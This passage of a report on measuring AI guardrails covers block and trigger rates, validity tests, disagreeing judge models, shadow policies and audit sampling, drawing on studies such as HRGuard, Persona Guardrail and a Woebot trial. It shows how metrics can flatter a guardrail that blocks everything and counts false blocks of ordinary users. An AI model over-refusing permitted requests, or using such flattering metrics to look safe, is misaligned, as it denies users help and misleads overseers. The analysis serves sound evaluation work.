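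The same calculation applies to a change in a guardrail's settings. In *Persona Guardrail*, adding the blocklist to the revised allowlist increased both correct and false blocks. In 10,000 turns of which 100 should be blocked, this change would produce about 2.7 more correct blocks and 454 more false ones. It would be worthwhile only if one correct block prevented roughly 170 times as much harm as one false block caused. That could be true when the correct block stops a bank transfer to a thief, but hardly when it stops an off-topic question to a travel agent.

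Averages can hide the most harmful false blocks. Most false blocks may delay the user by only a few seconds, while one that interrupts someone in crisis could do far more harm than all the others together. Accuracy labels may not reveal such cases either. If the policy says to block every mention of self-harm, reviewers who apply it literally will mark a block on a sympathetic reply as correct, which will raise the guardrail's measured recall and precision. To find these cases, reviewers have to read the blocked reply and judge whether the user would have been better off receiving it.

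## Validating the metric in tests and on live traffic

A metric is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains how social scientists check this for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as social status. They choose something observable to represent the quality, then test whether it does so well. For example, many American health programmes for the patients with the greatest needs used a model that predicted the cost of each patient's care, and treated cost as need. But cost also depends on access to care, so a model can predict it perfectly and still select the wrong people. Black patients made up only 18% of those one model selected.

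An accurate count of blocks can be a poor measure of protection but a good measure of how often guardrails interrupt customers. Its validity therefore depends on what it is used for. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so no single test can settle it.

Testing whether a metric is valid requires a definition of what it should measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. An operator with a written policy can base its definition on that policy, at least for measuring how often the guardrail enforces it.

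*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is about the success rates of attacks, but its argument applies to any rate. A rate from a test estimates some quantity in a wider population. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and each rate estimates its own quantity well. The paper's analogy is a hypothetical medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Adding patients would not make this comparison fair. Comparing one guardrail's trigger rate over 20-turn conversations with another's over five-turn conversations has the same fault.

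These ideas suggest five tests for an activity metric:

| Test | What to do | Result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Run the same recorded conversations through the guardrail and the detector twice. | The two rates differ by as much as the changes the operator wants to detect. |
| Threshold change | Move the guardrail's threshold so that a known number of decisions should change. | The rate stays the same or moves by a different amount. |
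| Harmless turns | Add ordinary turns to the end of each conversation. | A rate that should describe the guardrail's strictness rises or falls. |
| Independent outcomes | Ask reviewers who don't know the guardrail's decisions to judge the harm under several settings. | Settings that look more protective on the metric have no less harm. |
| Blocking everything | Replace the guardrail with one that blocks every turn. | The metric rates it as an improvement. |

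### Repetition and threshold changes

*HRGuard*, the study of relationship manipulation, unintentionally tested how consistently its judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores the same replies. In the main tests, the gates skipped the victims' dialogues, so the replies to victims were identical with and without Postgate, the gate that checks the model's answers. The judge still scored them separately for each condition. The share of victims judged to have received protective advice differed between the two scorings by an average of 1.2 percentage points across the eight models, and by up to 2.4 points. A two-point difference between any two conditions in this study could therefore come from the judge alone.

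The analyst should compare the two runs item by item, because comparing totals can hide much of the instability. In a set of 500 dialogues, a difference of 2.4 points is a net change of 12 labels, but the judge may have changed 40 in one direction and 28 in the other.

*HRGuard* also varied the two thresholds and the rate at which past risk fades, but the trigger rate for Llama-3.2-3B stayed at exactly 49.5%. The attackers scored too high for these changes to affect the decisions, so the constant rate doesn't mean that the metric failed.

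The results are more informative when the gate also checked victims, because some victims had scores near the threshold. Raising the thresholds from the lowest settings to the defaults reduced false blocks for Llama-3.2-3B from 42 victims to 38, and the trigger rate fell from 53.7% to 53.3%, or four dialogues in 1,000. For DeepSeek-v4-pro, false blocks fell from 37 to 26 and the trigger rate from 50.0% to 48.9%, or 11 dialogues. For both models, the drop in triggered dialogues equalled the drop in false blocks.

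These figures come from applying new rules to stored scores, so they confirm the arithmetic but not how a running system behaves. An operator can test the running system with recorded turns whose scores are known. If 30 of 1,000 turns score above 0.8 and 50 score above 0.7, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 should raise the block rate from 3% to 5%. If the dashboard still shows 3%, the new setting may not have reached the guardrail, or the log may be missing some blocks.

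### Harmless turns and blocking everything

The pooled turn rate fails the third test because harmless turns increase its denominator. Doubling the length of every conversation with questions about deliveries would halve the rate, even though the guardrail is just as strict. The trigger rate stays the same if the guardrail lets all the extra turns through, but false blocks on them can raise it. The block rate on forbidden turns passes the test because it excludes harmless turns.

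The harmless turns are added at the end because turns at the start can change how the agent or the guardrail behaves later. In *TACT-Bench*, for example, attacks succeeded more often after a legitimate request. If that happened, a change in the rate would reflect the change in behaviour as well as any fault in the metric.

Raw activity fails the fifth test if the operator reads a higher rate as better protection, since a guardrail that blocks everything has an activity of 100%. Outcome measures can fail it too. In *HRGuard*, the share of all dialogues with protective advice rose from 44.7% without a defence to 86.4% with Postgate. The advice is meant for victims, but the share in their dialogues was about 86% with or without Postgate, so the rise came from the attackers' dialogues, where the implied share went from about 3% to 87%.

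The fixed refusal ends by offering help with "healthy, respectful communication" and setting boundaries, and the judge evidently counted this as protective advice. A guardrail that sent the same text to everybody would probably score well on protective advice and have no harmful compliance. Reporting victims' results separately only solves this problem if the judge doesn't count the fixed text as good advice for them too. The false block rate for victims is a safer check, because refusing everybody would raise it to 100%.

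### Four judges of the same gate

The fourth test checks criterion validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as the extent to which a score agrees with an external measure of the same quality. The external measure must be independent. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two measures can give false confidence if both have the same flaw. In *HRGuard*'s main tests, GPT-4o-mini supplied the scores that triggered the gate and also judged whether harm remained, so any blind spot in that model would affect both.

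The researchers therefore had three other models judge the final dialogues. The table gives averages over all dialogues, including the victims'. Each of these judges skipped its own answers, so its average covers seven models instead of eight.

| Judge | Harmful compliance, no defence | Harmful compliance, Postgate | Refusals, no defence | Refusals, Postgate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.4% | 7.1% | 31.9% | 73.9% |
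| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 34.8% | 1.3% | 11.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.9% | 33.7% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.2% | 70.4% | 58.7% | 81.4% |

According to the Llama judge, the gate made the dialogues more harmful. The evidence suggests that this is the judge's actual result, and not a mislabelled column showing the share of safe dialogues. The text of the paper also describes harmful compliance as rising under this judge. Without a defence, the Llama judge gave its three highest rates to Gemma and the two DeepSeek models, the same three that GPT-4o-mini rated most harmful. If the column showed safety, these would be the safest models according to this judge.

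The rise is also hard to explain by anything the gate did, because Postgate adds only a fixed refusal and so can't increase the harmful help in a dialogue. *HRGuard* attributes the rise to the Llama judge, which tends to interpret refusals as harmful assistance. The figures support this, because at least 51.8% of the dialogues with Postgate received both labels (70.4% + 81.4% − 100%). A dialogue can deserve both if the model helps on turn 1 and the gate refuses on turn 2, but that help was already there without the gate. The fixed refusal mentions manipulation, deception and coercion, and perhaps the judge, a small model, reacts to those words.

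The result is therefore a reason to distrust the judge rather than the gate. Still, researchers who discard a judge after seeing its results could discard any judge they disagree with. It would be better to test every judge beforehand on a few answers with obvious labels, including the fixed refusal alone, and use only those that pass. Comparing how judges rank the models would not have revealed the problem here, since the Llama judge picked out the same three models as GPT-4o-mini.

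Harmful compliance also fell under the other three judges, by 8 to 34 percentage points depending on the judge. Their estimates of the rate without a defence range from 9% to 41%. Gemma's results look like a copying error, because its figures with and without Postgate are identical to the decimal under GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v4-flash. Without Gemma, the DeepSeek judge's average still falls from 31.6% to 0.1%.

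Human labels only partly validate the results. Two people labelled 160 dialogues and almost always agreed on what was an appropriate refusal (Cohen's kappa of 0.97), but they agreed only moderately on harmful assistance (0.52). GPT-4o-mini matched them well on refusals. On harm, it mostly agreed with them about which dialogues were harmless, and both the model and the annotators labelled the same dialogue harmful in only a few cases. The study also set the human label for harm to "no" whenever an annotator had marked an appropriate refusal, so the human labels could never show an appropriate refusal and harmful assistance in the same dialogue, a combination the Llama judge often found. Overall, there is good evidence that Postgate reduced harmful compliance on this benchmark, but much weaker evidence of how large the reduction was.

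### One refusal rate for several tendencies

Even with a perfect judge, a single refusal rate may combine tendencies that don't rise and fall together. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with results for 81 models on 398 requests from HarmBench. The researchers fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and used them to predict the remaining 20%. If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, adding more tendencies to the statistical models should hardly improve the predictions.

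Using more than one tendency improved the predictions. The best version with one tendency had a prediction error (log loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. A version with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests placed in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258. Dividing the requests into seven topics instead gave 0.255, which is hardly better. Many of the 81 models come from the same developers, so they are not 81 independent cases, but the gap between one tendency and three is large.

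Suppose one agent refuses 90% of direct requests, 80% of requests set in a scenario and 40% of requests for copyrighted text, while another refuses 70% of each. If there are equal numbers of each kind, both agents refuse 70% of requests overall. An operator worried about direct requests for dangerous information should prefer the first agent, but the combined rate doesn't distinguish them.

Stewart and colleagues left out three other sets of requests because they were too easy. Almost every model passed almost every item, and average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. Guardrail tests can have the same problem if every forbidden request is blatant, because a good guardrail and a mediocre one will both block nearly all of them.

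### Shadow policies

In live traffic, by contrast, nobody has labelled the requests. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) likens the logs of AI systems to California's reports on self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars had to report their mileage and how often the automated system disengaged. The companies chose their own vehicles, routes and conditions, so a low rate of disengagements per mile could mean a better system or easier roads. The state agency that collected the reports did not intend them to be used to rank companies. Similarly, a difference in block rates between two live services could come from their guardrails or from the requests they receive.

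An operator can compare two policies on the same traffic with a shadow test. The new policy checks a sample of live messages, and the system records its decisions alongside those of the active policy, but only the active policy affects what users receive. *Persona Guardrail* describes how Uber does this before it lets a new policy block anything. If the shadow test goes well, the operator applies the same version to a limited share of traffic and can restore the old one if something goes wrong. Each log entry includes the policy version, so an analyst can tell whether the block rate changed because the policy did.

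*Persona Guardrail* warns that neither the block rate nor the rate of disagreement between the active and shadow policies is an error rate. Suppose that, out of 10,000 turns, the active policy blocks 100 and the shadow policy would block 110, with 80 turns blocked by both. They disagree on 20 + 30 = 50 turns, or 0.5%. Reviewers find that the shadow policy is right on 45 of those 50. They also find 15 false blocks among the 80 shared blocks, and 40 forbidden turns that both policies let through. The active policy then has 45 + 15 + 40 = 100 errors, and the shadow policy has 5 + 15 + 40 = 60. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss 55 of the shadow policy's 60 errors, because they are on turns where the policies agree.

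Uber's procedure for unlabelled messages uses a stronger model as a judge. The judge receives the message and a description of what the agent may do, but not the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the judge and the guardrail disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. The errors found in that sample have to be scaled up before they are included in an error rate. Suppose the judge and the guardrail disagree on 200 of 10,000 turns, and reviewers find 100 guardrail errors among them. Reviewers also read 490 of the other 9,800 turns, one in 20, and find two errors, which represent about 40. The error rate is then about 140 in 10,000, or 1.4%. Dividing the 102 errors found by the 690 turns reviewed would give 15%.

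A shadow block doesn't interrupt the conversation, so the policy may also flag later turns that would not have occurred after a real block. The first shadow block in each conversation is therefore a better guide to live behaviour than the total number of shadow blocks.

### An audit of 100,000 turns

Suppose a guardrail checked 100,000 turns in a month and blocked 1,000 of them. Reviewers read a random sample of 200 blocked turns and find that 120 blocks were correct. They also read 1,000 of the 99,000 turns that passed and find two that the guardrail should have blocked. The estimates are:

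- correct blocks: 1,000 × 120/200 = 600;
- misses: 99,000 × 2/1,000 = 198;
- recall: 600/(600 + 198) = 75%.

The recall estimate is uncertain mainly because it rests on only two misses in a sample of 1,000 passed turns. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of misses runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%, or from 24 to 713 misses in the 99,000 passed turns, so recall could be anywhere from 46% to 96%. The uncertainty about correct blocks matters much less. Precision is between about 53% and 67%, which on its own would put recall between 73% and 77%, so reading more blocked turns would hardly help. Reading 10,000 passed turns and finding 20 misses would narrow the range for recall to about 66% to 83%, but it would take ten times the work.

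Without an interval, a reader might take the 75% as precise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper cites this, among other weaknesses, as a reason not to base policy decisions on benchmark results alone.

Reviewers could save time by looking where misses are likely. This is a good way to show that a guardrail misses a lot, but a poor way to show that it misses little. Suppose a judge model marks 1,000 of the passed turns as suspicious. Reviewers read 500 of those and find 90 misses, then read 500 of the other 98,000 and find none. The suspicious group must contain about 150 misses or more, so recall is at most about 80%. But finding none in 500 is still compatible with up to 720 misses among the other 98,000 turns, so recall could be as low as 39%.

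Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark one in 500 harmless turns as a miss, they will report about two misses per 1,000 turns even when there are none. The correction for detector error also applies to reviewers, but it is easier to have a second person read the few turns that the first reviewer marked as misses.

The reviewers should also see the blocked and passed turns mixed together, without the guardrail's decisions, so that a block doesn't influence their judgement. The log must therefore keep the original answer to each blocked turn. Reviewers also need the earlier turns, since some requests are only harmful in context. Sampling at most one turn per conversation prevents a single difficult customer from supplying both misses, but the analyst must then give more weight to turns from long conversations.

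### A trial with a full review

On a small enough service, people can read everything. Campellone, Flom and colleagues did so in a two-week trial of Woebot, a self-help chatbot for mood and anxiety (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, 2025). They randomly assigned 81 adults to a version that used a language model and 79 to a version that followed fixed rules. The trial took place in late 2023, with models that are now long out of date.

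The version with the language model had several guardrails. One classifier looked for messages suggesting that users might harm themselves or others, kept those messages from the model and offered a list of helplines. Another redirected off-topic messages. Further checks looked for banned words and formatting errors in the model's answers. After the trial, two team members reviewed each of the 2,207 generated responses and found that none gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question.

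With no failures in 2,207 responses, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.17%, or one in 600. It could be somewhat higher, because the responses went to only 81 people and responses to the same person are not independent. The reviewers worked for the company that made Woebot, which strengthens the case for an outside check.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The reviewers noted four undesirable responses that broke none of the rules. Three were replies in Spanish to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth told a user who was "hungover" that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The paper counts all four as passes in its results, but calls the three Spanish replies guardrail breaks in its discussion of limitations. Counting those three as failures would reduce the success rate to 99.9%. The remark about drinking counts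 as a pass either way, although it is arguably the worse problem.

A perfect score for delivered text could mean that the guardrails stopped many bad answers or that the model never wrote any. Campellone and colleagues don't report how many answers the output checks stopped, or how many of the blocked messages were harmless. A chatbot that replied "Sorry, let's try again" to everything would also have passed every rule. Users' ratings make it implausible that this happened here, since satisfaction was about the same in both groups (23.5 and 24 points).

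### Rates from live services

Published rates from services with real users have very different denominators:

| Service | Published rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Safeguards trigger in less than 5% | Sessions, but their number and length are missing |
| Uber's guardrail | 2.1% of prompts rejected as too long | 23,738 prompts |
| Uber's guardrail | False blocks below 1%, false approvals below 2% | Missing |
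| Woebot trial | Concerning language detected at least once for 25% | 81 participants |

These rates can't be compared with one another. The Woebot figure is a trigger rate per person over two weeks. Participants averaged 267 exchanges each, and the classifier made about 25 detections, so the rate per exchange was about 0.1%. The number of detections is approximate because the published table lists two participants with two detections each but gives their share as 6%, and the participant counts add up to 81 only if there were five. The classifier checked only free-text messages, so its rate per checked message would be higher if some exchanges contained no free-text messages.

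Uber's error rates would be the most useful figures because they measure accuracy rather than activity, but their meaning depends on the denominator, which isn't given. In its benchmark, *Persona Guardrail* calculates false approvals as a share of the messages that the guardrail should block. If the live rate is calculated the same way, and 100 of 10,000 messages should be blocked, a rate below 2% means that the guardrail misses fewer than two of them. If the live rate is a share of all messages, the guardrail could miss all 100 and the rate would still be only 1%.
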